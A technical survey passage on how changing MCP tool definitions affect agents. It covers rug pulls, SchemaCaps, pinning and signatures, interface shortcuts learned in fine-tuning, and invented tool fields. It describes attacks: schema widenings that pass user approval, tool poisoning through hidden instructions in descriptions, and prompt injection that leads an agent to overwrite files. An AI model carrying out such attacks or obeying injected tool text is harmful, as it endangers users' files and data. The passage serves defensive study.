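A user's approval covers only the version of the tool they judged, but the harness usually stores the decision under the tool's name. The protocol does not solve this problem. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), points out that the protocol does not require cryptographic proof of a server's identity or of the integrity of its content. In practice, a harness trusts whatever it finds at a web address or a local path.

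*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined how eight products handled a change to a tool's schema during a session, as of the end of September 2026. The test server removed a restriction that had kept its `read_file` tool inside a safe folder and added an argument for a web address to which the tool could send data. The tool's name and description stayed the same. The official MCP libraries for TypeScript and Python each sent a call that only the new schema allowed. VS Code's source code showed that its approvals depend on the tool's name and therefore survive the change. Claude Code's documentation suggested the same.

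Vercel's AI software kit can report changed definitions, but only if a developer turns the feature on. The security scanner mcp-scan compared only descriptions, so it gave no warning, and later versions dropped that comparison. The researchers could not determine what Claude Desktop and Cursor do. None of the other six prompted for a new approval.

How often rug pulls happen in practice remains unknown. The moved endpoints in Kraishan's census outwardly resemble rug pulls, but Kraishan does not claim that any were malicious.

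### Updates that break nothing but allow more

Suppose the museum's search tool runs on the user's computer, and the museum adds an optional argument, `save_to`, a file path where the tool saves its results. Every old call still works, so the update passes a conventional compatibility check. But an agent that could previously only search can now write files, and may overwrite existing ones. A prompt injection planted in a web page could therefore make the agent overwrite the user's files, which was impossible before the update.

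Ameur and colleagues found a real case of this kind in Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets agents run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 also accepted `shell`, which selects the program that interprets the command. If a user wrote a rule about safe commands with one shell in mind, that rule no longer determines what may run once the agent can choose the shell.

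Backward compatibility can conflict with control over what an agent can do. Let *S* be the set of calls that the old schema accepts and *S*′ the set that the new one accepts. An update is backward compatible if *S* ⊆ *S*′, which means that every old call is still valid. To be sure that the agent has gained no new options, the user needs *S*′ ⊆ *S*. Adding an optional argument to a schema that rejects unknown fields keeps every old call valid but also allows new ones. Making an optional argument compulsory invalidates some old calls and allows no new ones.

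The second test still misses some changes, because a call can leave arguments out. If the museum moved the default for `save_to` from a temporary folder to the user's desktop, both schemas would accept the same calls, but a call without that argument would write to a different place. Ameur and colleagues therefore compare effective values. The effective value of an argument is the value in the call, or else the default declared in the schema, or else a special symbol that means the server decides. An update is safe in their sense if

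π<sub>*K*</sub>[*S*′] ⊆ π<sub>*K*</sub>[*S*],

where *K* is the set of arguments that matter for control and π<sub>*K*</sub> gives the combinations of effective values they can take. By default, *K* contains every argument, so a publisher gains nothing by giving a dangerous argument an innocent name. It also covers any fields that the schema accepts without listing them. If an update fails the test, or if the software cannot decide, the harness suspends the tool and asks the user.

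To see how often such updates occur, the researchers examined the official reference servers and the 15 most downloaded third-party servers on npm that could list their tools without real credentials. They sampled up to 20 releases per server from January 2025 to September 2026 and installed each with dependencies from its publication date. The 604 releases that responded, from 39 servers, formed 565 pairs of successive releases.

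These pairs contained 1,197 changes to the schemas of existing tools. The official servers had 87 changes in 337 pairs, while the third-party servers had 1,110 in 228 pairs, or almost five per pair. A study of only the official servers would badly underestimate how much popular tools change.

Of the 1,197 changes, 580 kept every old call valid, and 412 of these widened at least one argument or allowed undeclared fields. The 412 include new page-size options as well as new file paths. Changes matter more for security when they affect arguments that determine what a tool acts on, where it sends data, whose account it uses or how it runs. A simple program that searched for suspicious argument names flagged 84 changes as possible cases. Two authors then labelled a sample of the arguments by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. They confirmed 66 of the 84 and found 10 the program had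 missed, so there are at least 76 such changes.

All 84 flagged changes occurred in six third-party servers, and two of those servers account for 62. One, which controls mobile devices, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. The other, which tracks software errors, added a regional web address to 15 tools. When the researchers resampled the servers, the flagged share of compatible changes ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%. The study is therefore strong evidence that widely used servers make such updates, but a poor basis for estimating how many do. It also left out remote servers, which users have less chance to inspect.

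Ameur and colleagues also counted how often different rules would have asked the user to approve an existing tool again.

| When the harness asks again | Requests for approval | What passes without a request |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 | Only changes outside the definition |
| Any change to the schema | 1,197 | Rewritten descriptions |
| Any schema change that may break an old call | 617 | The 412 compatible widenings, and rewritten descriptions |
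| Any possible widening (SchemaCaps) | 645 | Narrower schemas, and rewritten descriptions |
| Widening of arguments with suspicious names (SchemaCaps) | 413 | The same, plus widenings that the name check misses |

Every rule would also trigger requests to the user about 907 newly added tools. The compatibility rule and the default SchemaCaps rule trigger almost the same number of requests, but for different changes. The compatibility rule triggers them for updates that may break old calls, which a model can often handle by reading the new schema. It lets through all 412 updates that give the agent new options.

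The researchers replayed six of the real updates, including the one to Desktop Commander. The compatibility rule accepted all six, while SchemaCaps and a plain schema comparison stopped them all. The tests did not use a language model, although the rule acts on definitions and calls regardless of what produced them.

In a benchmark of artificial schema changes, an earlier version of SchemaCaps let through 27 of the 330 changes that widened something. Most of these removed a required argument or one with a default, leaving the server to choose the value. The corrected version let through none of the widening changes in that benchmark or in a second artificial set. However, the same researchers wrote the rule, the benchmark and the labels, and they settled the final classification after seeing the data.

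### Pinning, signatures and renewed approval

Pinning is the simplest protection. The harness records the approved definition, usually as a short digital fingerprint, and refuses or flags any other. This reliably catches changed definitions but causes many interruptions. In the SchemaCaps sample, 807 of the 2,004 requests under full pinning concerned only a description or title. A harness could avoid these by pinning only the schema, but the description is part of the model's prompt, so a publisher could then hide instructions to the model in it, an attack called tool poisoning. SchemaCaps acknowledges that it has the same gap, so a harness that uses it needs a separate check for descriptions.

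Pinning also doesn't stop a remote server from changing. Suppose a harness has pinned the museum's old definition when the server renames `period` to `era`. The harness can hide the tool until the user decides whether to approve the new definition, as the SchemaCaps prototype does, but then the agent can't finish its task. If the harness keeps showing the model the old definition and lets the calls through, the model will keep sending `period`, and a lenient catalogue will return 4,870 objects instead of 312. Pinning, which is meant to protect against rug pulls, can therefore cause a silent failure unless the harness also blocks the calls.

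Bhatt and colleagues propose ETDI, a system in which a publisher uses a private key to sign each version of a tool's definition, including its schema and the permissions it needs. The harness checks the signature with the publisher's public key and stores a fingerprint of what the user approved. It asks for approval again when a new version arrives, or when the content changes but the version number doesn't. The signature prevents an outsider from passing off a tool as the publisher's own, which pinning can't do the first time the harness sees a tool. It doesn't show that the tool is safe, because a dishonest publisher, or someone who steals the publisher's key, can sign a harmful version, although the harness would still ask the user to approve it.

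ETDI would require publishers to manage keys and harness developers to add the checks. The ETDI paper includes working code but does not measure how well it performs or how users respond to approval requests. Users are a weak point of every method here. Ameur and colleagues warn that even 645 requests over 21 months encourage people to approve without reading, and they did not test how many requests a user would consider unnecessary.

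All these methods examine definitions, so they miss a change made only on the server. In the staged tests of SchemaCaps, a change of behaviour behind an identical schema got past every rule, including full pinning. ETDI tries to detect more changes by adding a fingerprint of the formal specification of the service behind the tool. This would reveal a change in the specification, but a publisher can change the program or its data without changing the specification, as happened with the wallpaper tool. If the altered program keeps its old definition, specification and declared permissions, the old signature remains valid and nothing triggers a new approval request from the harness.

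Limiting what a tool can access would protect better against that attack. Bhatt and colleagues suggest a separate program that checks, before each call, whether the tool may perform that action on that file at that time. They note that this works only if every access goes through the check. A wallpaper program that can open files directly on the user's computer would bypass it, unless the operating system also confined the program.

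For tools that users install locally, a harness can pin the program itself. Kraishan recommends recording a fingerprint of the installed package, so that new code cannot run unnoticed. This also delays bug fixes, and the fingerprint may not cover other packages that the tool loads without a fixed version. The census flagged this weakness in 3% of the scanned servers. For remote tools, Kraishan recommends pinning the host, which would reveal a move to another address but not a change to the program at the same address.

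Even a pinned local program may depend on a remote database. If the museum reclassifies its objects of uncertain date, the same package will send the same request and receive a count of 340 instead of 312. Every fingerprint and signature will still match, so only someone who compares the two counts will notice the change.

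## Dependence on interface details learned in training

An agent can mishandle a tool simply because it looks different from the tools in the model's training, even if the tool itself has never changed. Developers train models on sessions that repeat the same tool names and argument formats, so a model may learn only to reproduce those strings instead of learning how to do the tasks. A controlled study found this in small and older models. A report on two recent Claude models suggests that something similar may happen in much more capable models, though the cause there is uncertain.

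### Learning what a tool means or what it is called

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, examined a common way of training agents. Developers record the sessions of a strong "teacher" model as it works through tasks with a set of tools. These recordings are called trajectories. Developers then train another model to reproduce each of the teacher's actions, given everything that came before it in the session. This is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means further training an existing model on examples of correct output.

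Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of recorded sessions with the museum's catalogue. The model could learn that `search_catalogue` counts the objects that match some filters. It would then recognise the tool if the museum renamed it `find_objects` and kept the description. But the model could instead learn that the string `search_catalogue` usually follows a question about museum objects, and then it might keep writing the old name. Gu and colleagues call the first result semantic learning and the second an interface shortcut. A test with the original tool names can't distinguish them, because both produce the right call.

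### The PIPE test

The PIPE test renames the actions a model can take in a simulated environment, such as a shop or a household. A small program between the model and the simulation replaces the old action names in the text the model reads, and translates the new names back before the simulation receives them. If the model writes an old name, the program returns an error. The tasks, the simulation's code and the descriptions of what each action does stay the same.

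Each environment has two renamed versions, one using synonyms and the other meaningless codes. In the shopping simulation WebShop, `search` and `click` become `find` and `press` in the first version and `z1` and `z2` in the second. Several reviewers checked that the synonyms kept the original meaning, although a few are odd, such as `unseal` for `open` and `bag` for `inventory` in the household simulation ALFWorld. Renaming might therefore make a task harder for any model, so the study also needed models without the special training.

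The researchers applied PIPE to 16 environments from AgentBench and AgentGym. For the ten from AgentGym, they tested four open-weight models (Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion) before and after fine-tuning them. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because each model is its own control. The table shows the four models' average scores, out of 100, in the three most informative environments.

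| Environment | Training | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Before | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| | After | 46 | 31 | 23 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | Before | 50 | 46 | 43 |
| | After | 84 | 61 | 54 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Before | 16 | 12 | 13 |
| | After | 87 | 73 | 80 |

In ALFWorld, training added 14 points with the original names and none with the synonyms. With the meaningless codes, the trained models did worse than before training. The larger Qwen3 had the same weakness as the smallest model, falling from 49 to 44 with synonyms and from 45 to 36 with codes. The models kept less than half of their gains in SciWorld and most of them in WebShop. Fine-tuning evidently taught the models both skills that carry over to new names and habits tied to the original ones, in proportions that varied greatly between environments.

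Results in the other seven environments were mixed and mostly smaller. Four of those environments have only 20 or 25 tasks, so one task changes the score by four or five points. The training also caused some declines in performance unrelated to names. With the original action names, the larger Qwen3 solved all 25 mazes before fine-tuning and only eight afterwards.

On AgentBench, the researchers tested agents that others had already trained, including AgentLM, a family built on Meta's Llama 2 models from 2023. These agents had the largest losses. In AgentBench's version of WebShop, the 13-billion-parameter AgentLM scored 61 with the original names, 4 with synonyms and 3 with codes. The 70-billion-parameter version fell from 50 to 2 with synonyms and 0 with codes. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which did not have this training, scored slightly higher with synonyms and codes than with the original names.

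The AgentBench comparison is weaker because it compares AgentLM with models from another developer, not with Llama 2 before training. One of those controls, GPT-5-mini, scored 36 with the original names and 34 with synonyms, but only 1 with codes. A model can evidently have trouble with meaningless names even without fine-tuning on these sessions, so the results with synonyms are better evidence of a shortcut.

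Agent-FLAN, another model trained on AgentBench sessions, lost less in most environments. This might be because its developers had tried to separate skill at a task from skill at a format, but its original scores were often close to zero and so could not fall much. In WebShop, its score still fell from 46 to 14 and 0.

### Old names, even after a correction

The most direct evidence of a shortcut is that trained agents keep using the old names. In SciWorld with synonyms, the smallest Gemma made about 13 calls per task with old names after training, compared with 0.15 before. The larger Qwen3 made 3.9, compared with 0.03. Gu and colleagues show two sessions in which the agent repeated the mistake after being clearly corrected. In one, the error read "Invalid Action: click. Use press instead.", and the agent's next action was another `click`. In Xu and Wu's experiments, naming the right tool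 or call often let agents recover, but a strong enough habit can apparently override that advice.

The models without special training also had habits. In an environment for database queries, PIPE renames only the label at the start of a code block, from `sql` to `query`. Before any fine-tuning, the smallest Gemma wrote the old label about seven times per task, and its score fell from 9 to 1. Programmers commonly label such code `sql`, so the model probably picked up the habit from ordinary text. In other environments, the scores of models without special training may have stayed stable partly because the action names there didn't follow a public convention.

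A further control makes both sets of names valid at once and counts which the model prefers. For task *k* of *K*, let *o*<sub>*k*</sub> be the number of calls with original names and *s*<sub>*k*</sub> the number with synonyms. The study defines interface reliance as

IR = exp[(1/*K*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> ln((*o*<sub>*k*</sub> + 1) / (*s*<sub>*k*</sub> + 1))].

An IR of 1 means no overall preference, and 3 means roughly three calls with an original name for every call with a synonym. The logarithm stops one long task from dominating the result. For example, a task with 20 original calls and no synonym calls has a ratio of 21, and a task with a single synonym call has a ratio of 0.5. Their ordinary mean is 10.75, while IR is 3.2. The researchers ran every test twice, once with the original names listed first and once with the synonyms first, because models may favour whichever names come first.

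In SciWorld, the four models had values between 0.22 and 0.88 before training and between 2.65 and 7.69 afterwards. They had gone from slightly preferring the synonyms to clearly preferring the names in their training data. But in AgentBench's WebShop, the two AgentLM models tested had values of 1.00 and 0.93, although renaming had cost them almost their entire score. A preference for old names can't be the whole explanation of that collapse. (A value near 1 is also ambiguous, because a task in which the agent makes no valid call contributes a ratio of exactly 1.)

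### When shortcuts form

Gu and colleagues also followed one Qwen3 model through eight passes over its training data. On database tasks, early training raised its score with the original names and lowered it with changed names. Later training closed much of that gap, but in SciWorld the gap never closed. A developer who saves the version that scores best on the original interface may therefore pick an unusually brittle one, and wouldn't know without testing it with changed names.

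The researchers suspect that shortcuts form when a model has to learn many tools from few examples, so they suggest training on simpler sessions that each concentrate on one tool. SciWorld has 26 action names and ALFWorld has 13, while TextCraft, a crafting game where losses were small, has three. The idea is plausible, but the study didn't vary the number of tools, and one result doesn't fit. AgentLM's losses on AgentBench's WebShop, which has only two actions, were among the worst of all.

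Every model that the study found to depend on names learned in training was small or old by the standards of 2026. Each had also been trained to imitate a narrow set of examples, and a model with far broader training might not develop the same dependence.

### Invented fields in Pi's edit tool

In July 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher described a stranger failure with the coding harness Pi in *Better Models*. Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, explains that he wrote Pi partly because existing harnesses handled tool calls from self-hosted models badly. Pi's edit tool takes a file path and a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. A faulty call looks like this (the file and its contents are invented, but the extra field is one that Ronacher saw):

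```json
{
  "path": "labels.txt",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "Roman glas",
      "newText": "Roman glass",
      "requireUnique": true
    }
  ]
}
```

The field `requireUnique` does not appear in the schema or description. Other calls contained `matchCase`, `notes`, `cost` or `oldText2`. In the faulty calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new texts were correct to the last byte, and Pi rejected the calls only because of the extra field. The model then saw an error and usually tried again, so the mistake typically wasted one step.

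He was surprised that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 both added fields when older Claude models didn't. He recalled that Opus 4.5 had adapted very well to unfamiliar edit tools. The OpenAI coding models he tried didn't show the problem either.

The failure also depended on the conversation. A fresh request to edit a file never produced it. When Ronacher continued a session from the other developer, about 20% of Opus 4.8's calls failed. When he removed the model's earlier reasoning from the history, the rate halved. With strict decoding, the failure disappeared from his runs.

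### The forgiving-harness hypothesis

Ronacher's explanation is that Anthropic's newer models learned to use tools in a harness that tolerates mistakes. His argument has five steps:

1. Anthropic trains recent Claude models partly in its own harness, Claude Code, or in something very similar.
2. Claude Code silently repairs malformed calls. Besides dropping unknown fields, it accepts `old_str` where its schema has `old_string`, converts values of the wrong type and fixes broken characters.
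3. A malformed call in such a harness can still complete the task and earn the full reward, so training does little to discourage it.
4. Meanwhile the model gets used to Claude Code's own edit tool, which takes one old text, one new text and an optional extra field, `replace_all`.
5. In Pi, the model still tends to add an extra field after the new text. Since it has learned no name for one in this format, it makes up something plausible, and the name varies from call to call.

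Only the second step rests on direct inspection of Claude Code, and the rest is inference from outside the company. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked Anthropic's Cat Wu how much her team interacts with the people who train the models. She said the two teams work closely and meet often to discuss what the next models should be able to do. That makes the first step more believable, but she didn't say models train inside Claude Code.

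A small calculation shows how the third step would work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the outputs that earn more reward more likely. Let *q* be the probability that the model adds an invented field to an otherwise correct call, *R*<sub>clean</sub> the expected reward without the field and *R*<sub>extra</sub> the expected reward with it. The average reward is

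*J* = (1 − *q*) *R*<sub>clean</sub> + *q* *R*<sub>extra</sub>,

so its slope with respect to *q* is *R*<sub>extra</sub> − *R*<sub>clean</sub>. A negative slope means that training pushes *q* down. The rewards below are invented for illustration.

| What the training harness does with the extra field | Reward for a clean call | Reward with the field | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops it silently | 1 | 1 | 0 |
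| Rejects the call, and 95% of retries succeed | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Rejects the call and ends the attempt | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the harness silently repairs malformed tool calls, training does not discourage the model from making them. Rejecting a malformed call and allowing a retry without penalty discourages the habit only a twentieth as strongly as ending the attempt, so strict checking in training might not be enough. A developer could deduct a small amount of reward for each repair during training and still keep the repairs in the released product.

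A slope of zero explains why a habit would survive training, but not why it would appear only in newer models. The hypothesis relies on its last two steps to explain that, and the evidence for them is weaker. The invented fields do appear where the hypothesis predicts, just after a long passage of new text, when the model has to decide whether to close the entry or add something. But a model might also lose track of the format at that point for other reasons.

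### Strict decoding as a remedy

A model writes a call one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text, and gives every possible next token a probability *p*. With strict decoding, the provider's software first turns the tool's schema into a grammar. At each point it works out the set *A* of tokens that the grammar allows, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest:

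*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ<sub>*u* ∈ *A*</sub> *p*(*u*) for each *t* in *A*.

Suppose the model has just written the new text in a call to Pi's tool, and it gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.8 and a comma, which would start another field, 0.2. If the schema allows no other fields, the comma is forbidden and the bracket's probability becomes 1. This prevents the model from adding `requireUnique`, though its underlying tendency to do so may be unchanged.

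Providers can't enforce every schema this way. Anthropic limits how complex tool definitions can be in strict mode and refuses requests that exceed the limit, which Ronacher guesses is why Claude Code doesn't use the mode. According to a ticket by WordPress developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept rules about structure, such as required fields and lists of permitted values, but reject or strip rules about minimum values, text length and patterns. The museum could therefore restrict models to a fixed list of periods, but it would still have to check the minimum for `limit` after the model has written the call.

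Strict decoding also enforces whichever schema the provider received. If the museum has renamed `period` to `era` but the harness has cached the old definition, the model can write `period` but not `era`, even after reading an error message that gives `era` as the correct name.

The effect of strict decoding on the quality of a model's work is disputed. Ronacher used to be sceptical of the method because constraining the output can make it worse. He still thinks this can happen, but the Pi failure has made him more favourable. In Pi, the constraint blocks only a useless field after the real work is done. In other cases, the blocked field could carry part of the request. If the museum's schema had no period filter, a model asked to count Roman glass might add one anyway and get a useful error from a strict server. Strict decoding would instead produce a valid search for all glass, and the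 model would report the wrong count unless it noticed the omission. Ronacher's runs don't settle the dispute because he counted rejected calls and did not compare the quality of the finished work.

Another remedy is to give each model the kind of tool it was trained to use. Commenting on Ronacher's post, Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI has described training its models to use a different editing tool, `apply_patch`, and asks whether harnesses like Pi should include several edit tools and choose between them by model. This would probably reduce errors, but harness developers would then have to keep up with formats that model developers choose and may not document. The edit tool in Claude Code already differs from the text-editing tool in Anthropic's public documentation.

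### What would test the hypothesis

Ronacher's 20% figure comes from a single session, and he doesn't give the number of runs behind it. He left out Anthropic's Fable model because he couldn't rule out that the service would switch him to Opus without telling him. It is still unknown whether the problem persists in later models.

One case also can't establish the cause. The conversation history clearly matters, since removing the earlier reasoning halved the rate, and models tend to imitate what is already in their context. Pi's format is also quite new. Pi's *Changelog* says the list of replacements became the tool's only input format in March 2026. The older Claude models handled the same format, so novelty alone doesn't explain the failures, but Anthropic may have changed many things between those models and the newer ones. The comparison with OpenAI's models doesn't isolate the cause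 either, since they differ in their training, their call format and possibly in how the provider constrains their output.

PIPE supports the general idea that training can tie a model to an interface. However, its models learned by imitation and then wrote names they had seen, whereas the Claude models wrote names that were in neither schema. PIPE also provides no evidence about whether silent repairs caused this.

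A direct test would train four copies of one open-weight model by reinforcement learning on the same editing tasks. Two copies would use a harness that silently drops unknown fields, and two would use one that penalises them. In each pair, one copy would train with a flat edit tool that has an optional extra field, like Claude Code's, and the other with a nested tool that has none. The experimenters would then give all four copies and the original model a new nested tool, count the invented fields with strict decoding off, and repeat everything with several random seeds. If Ronacher is right, the copy trained with the flat tool in the harness that drops unknown fields should invent the most fields. If both flat-tool copies invent equally many, and more than the nested-tool copies, the cause is the familiar format rather than the silent repairs.

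Outsiders could run an easier check on the Claude models themselves by reshaping Pi's edit tool to match Claude Code's and replaying the sessions that trigger the failure. If the models stopped inventing fields, that would support the fourth and fifth steps of the argument. It would not show whether the habit survived training because the rewards were forgiving, which only a comparison of training runs can show.

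## Experiments that rename, add and alter tools

In PIPE, renaming tools did the most damage to models fine-tuned on the original names. The experiments in this section test models as released and change the tools while keeping the task the same. The results vary widely. Most models lost a few percent of their accuracy when a few similar tools were added to a single call, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost about a seventh of their score on longer tasks when whole servers changed repeatedly.

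All of these experiments introduce the changed tools at the start of a new conversation, so the model has no earlier calls to the old version in its context. They measure whether the new version is harder to use, but not what happens when a tool changes while an agent is using it.

### Adding tools that resemble the right one

*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025), an early study of giving agents more tools to choose from, used 200 single-call tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. For each task, one language model wrote requests related to the original, and another wrote a tool to serve each new request. The researchers discarded any new tool that duplicated the one the task needed. The average number of tools to choose from rose from 2.7 to 5.6, and the added tools were close in subject to the correct one.

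All nine models lost between 1% and 8% of their original accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 97.5% to 96.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 91.5% to 89.0%, and the small Granite 3.1 from 94.5% to 87.0%. In most of the new errors, the agent chose the wrong tool or gave the right tool a wrong argument. For example, when asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one agent requested the whole league table instead of just the club's ranking. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although an agent could have found the answer in the table if allowed one more step.

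The same study shows how scoring can exaggerate fragility. When the researchers reworded the user's request but left the tools unchanged, accuracy fell by 8% to 19%. However, 70% to 90% of the errors were mismatched argument values, such as "Miami, FL" where the answer key accepted "Miami, Florida". Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of the drop to the incomplete answer key.

In October 2026, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the effect of adding a tool with that of other changes. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, 300 tasks from DICE-Bench, in which the model reads a conversation between several people and writes the tool call they need. One test changed only the descriptions, by adding promotional language or outdated examples with old field names. Another renamed or reordered the parameters, and a third added one distractor tool with an overlapping description.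 The last column of the table shows the loss as a number of tasks.

| What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Net tasks lost, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 76.0% | 74.7% | 1.3 | 4 |
| Schema | 76.7% | 76.0% | 0.7 | 2 |
| One distractor added | 75.7% | 71.0% | 4.7 | 14 |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 5.0 | 15 |

The four figures for accuracy before the change should be identical, because they come from the same model, tasks and tools. They differ by up to one point, or three tasks, even though the researchers set the model's sampling randomness to zero. The losses from changing descriptions and schemas are about that size, so they may be noise. The loss from adding the distractor is too large to be noise.

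However, each of these tasks originally came with only one tool, so a reworded description could not lead the model to choose a different one. The distractor also made a larger difference than one extra tool would in a long list, because the model previously had no choice to make. Faghih, Wang and colleagues, in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, found that some edits to a tool's description can drastically increase a model's use of it when alternatives are available. The loss of 1.3 points is therefore a poor guide to how a reworded description would affect an agent with two dozen tools.

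With the distractor present, the model's new errors were mostly invalid or incomplete calls rather than calls to the wrong tool. In the main run with all three changes, 22 tasks went from right to wrong, 20 of them with invalid or incomplete calls. The researchers also ran 200 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard with harsher changes, including three distractors. There, 45 tasks went from right to wrong, all with invalid or incomplete calls. Often the model had left out the tool's name.

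### Repairing an invalid call

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also built a repair method, SchemaShield-Lite, which starts from a schema check on each call. Suppose that the museum has renamed `period` to `era`, made it compulsory and added the tool `search_loans`, but has left an example with `period` in the description. Asked about Roman glass, the model writes the arguments `{"material": "glass", "period": "roman"}` and no tool name. The repair would go like this:

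1. **Validation.** The software checks the tool name, the compulsory arguments and the structure of the call. There is no tool name, so it doesn't know which schema to apply.
2. **Choice of a visible tool.** The software asks the model to try again with the tools it could already see. The model chooses `search_catalogue` but still writes `period`.
3. **Validation against the chosen tool.** The software finds that the compulsory argument `era` is missing.
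4. **Constrained retry.** The software sends the model the user's request, a compact summary of the tool, the faulty call and the list of errors. Where the provider allows it, the model can now call only `search_catalogue`. It writes `{"material": "glass", "era": "roman"}`.

The method works only if the validator finds a fault. If the model had written a valid call to `search_loans`, the software would have sent it and the user would have received a count of the wrong objects. If `era” had stayed optional and the schema had allowed unlisted arguments, the call with `period` could also have passed validation and failed without an error.

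The researchers compared repair with two simpler ways of giving Qwen3.5-9B another attempt. They either sent the same prompt again or told the model that its call was invalid and listed the available tools.

| Tasks | No second attempt | Same prompt again | Told the call was invalid, with a list of tools | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-Bench | 71.3% | 72.7% | 75.3% | 81.3% |
| Berkeley leaderboard | 59.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 79.5% |

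Sending the same prompt again is a weak control, because a model with its randomness set to zero will mostly repeat the same call. The prompt with the list of tools is a better comparison, and full repair beat it by 6 and 17 points. The list of specific errors and the restriction to one tool therefore seem to matter more than the second attempt.

In the main runs, repair restored 19 of the 22 lost tasks on DICE-Bench and 33 of the 45 on the Berkeley leaderboard. It broke none of the tasks that the model still passed after the changes. It also corrected some tasks that the model had failed with the original tools, 10 on DICE-Bench and 12 on the Berkeley leaderboard. Part of the gain is therefore not recovery from interface drift, and repair can raise the score above its level before the change.

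The software attempted a repair on 16% of the DICE-Bench tasks and 32% of the Berkeley tasks, which increased token use by 33% and 47% respectively. In a timed rerun on the Berkeley tasks, repair added an average of about 3.5 seconds to calls that took about nine seconds.

Repair helped some models much less than others. On the Berkeley tasks, it raised the larger Qwen3.5-35B from 63.5% to 84.5%, but Meta's Llama-4-Scout only from 63.5% to 66.5%. Of the 11 tasks that Llama had stopped solving after the changes, repair restored only one. In 43 cases, repair had no tool to work with because Llama had omitted the tool name. GPT-4o-mini had much less to repair, since the changes had lowered its accuracy only from 86.5% to 84.0%. Repair brought it to 86.0%, a gain small enough to be chance.

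Preventing the errors may use fewer resources than repairing them. In another set of runs, the researchers put a compact summary of each tool, with its current field names, into the first prompt. Accuracy on the changed Berkeley tools was 81.0% with the summary and no repair, compared with 64.0% with neither and 79.5% with full repair. The researchers treat these results as an upper bound because the repair step was given the correct tool. Still, the results suggest that a clean definition can prevent many of the errors, and the museum could start by deleting its outdated example.

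### Stricter schemas and better error reports

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested whether the form of a tool's definition matters when its content stays the same. They built a simulated software system in which an agent searches logs, reads settings and repairs code. They generated a prose description and a JSON Schema from one master definition of each tool. A third version used the same schema and returned a structured report after every invalid call, stating which field was wrong and what it should contain.

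The experiment used Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, on eight tasks with limits of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. The table shows the average number of faulty calls per run.

| Kind of faulty call | Prose | Schema | Schema with error reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid under the tool's definition | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid, but failed when executed | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid, but unsuitable for the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

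The schema reduced invalid calls by about 31%, but calls that did nothing for the task more than tripled. Together, these two kinds of faulty call averaged about 6.9 per run with prose and 6.8 with a schema, while the average step limit was seven. The model wasted nearly every step in both conditions, and the schema mostly replaced invalid calls with valid but useless ones. The model completed no tasks with any of the three versions.

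The error reports made no measurable difference, but their value is hard to test on a model that never completes a task. The larger Qwen3.5-9B did benefit from specific validation errors in the repair experiment. The *SilentProbe* audit found that schemas clearly helped when the description omitted the permitted values, because the schema then added information. Sigdel and Baral deliberately ruled out this effect by giving every version the same content. Their study supports only the narrow conclusion that a schema can reduce formatting errors without improving a weak model's choice of action.

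### Long tasks on modified servers

The July 2026 benchmark *MCPEvol-Bench* tests more capable models on longer tasks. The researchers selected 123 servers, with 1,272 tools in total, from those whose release histories they had studied. They left out servers that need an access key, although they say that such servers usually change more often. DeepSeek-Chat wrote 201 tasks, such as finding a morning train from Beijing to Shanghai and adding it to a travel plan. An average task needs 4.4 tool calls across 3.8 servers, with about 26 tools available to the model.

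The researchers derived 11 kinds of modification from the release histories:

| Level | Modifications |
|---|---|
| Tool | Add a tool; replace one; remove one and move its function into another; add one and rewrite related descriptions |
| Parameter | Add optional parameters; change types or constraints; remove parameters; add or remove parameters and rewrite the tool's description |
| Description | Rewrite the tool's description; rewrite its parameters' descriptions; rewrite both |

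Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the modifications by editing the servers' source code. In each round it chose one of the 11 kinds for a server, and DeepSeek-Chat then wrote tests to check that the changed tools worked. The agents attempted every task on the original servers, after three rounds and after five. DeepSeek-Chat judged how well they fulfilled the task on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the scores for seven of the 12 models:

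| Model | Original | After three rounds | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

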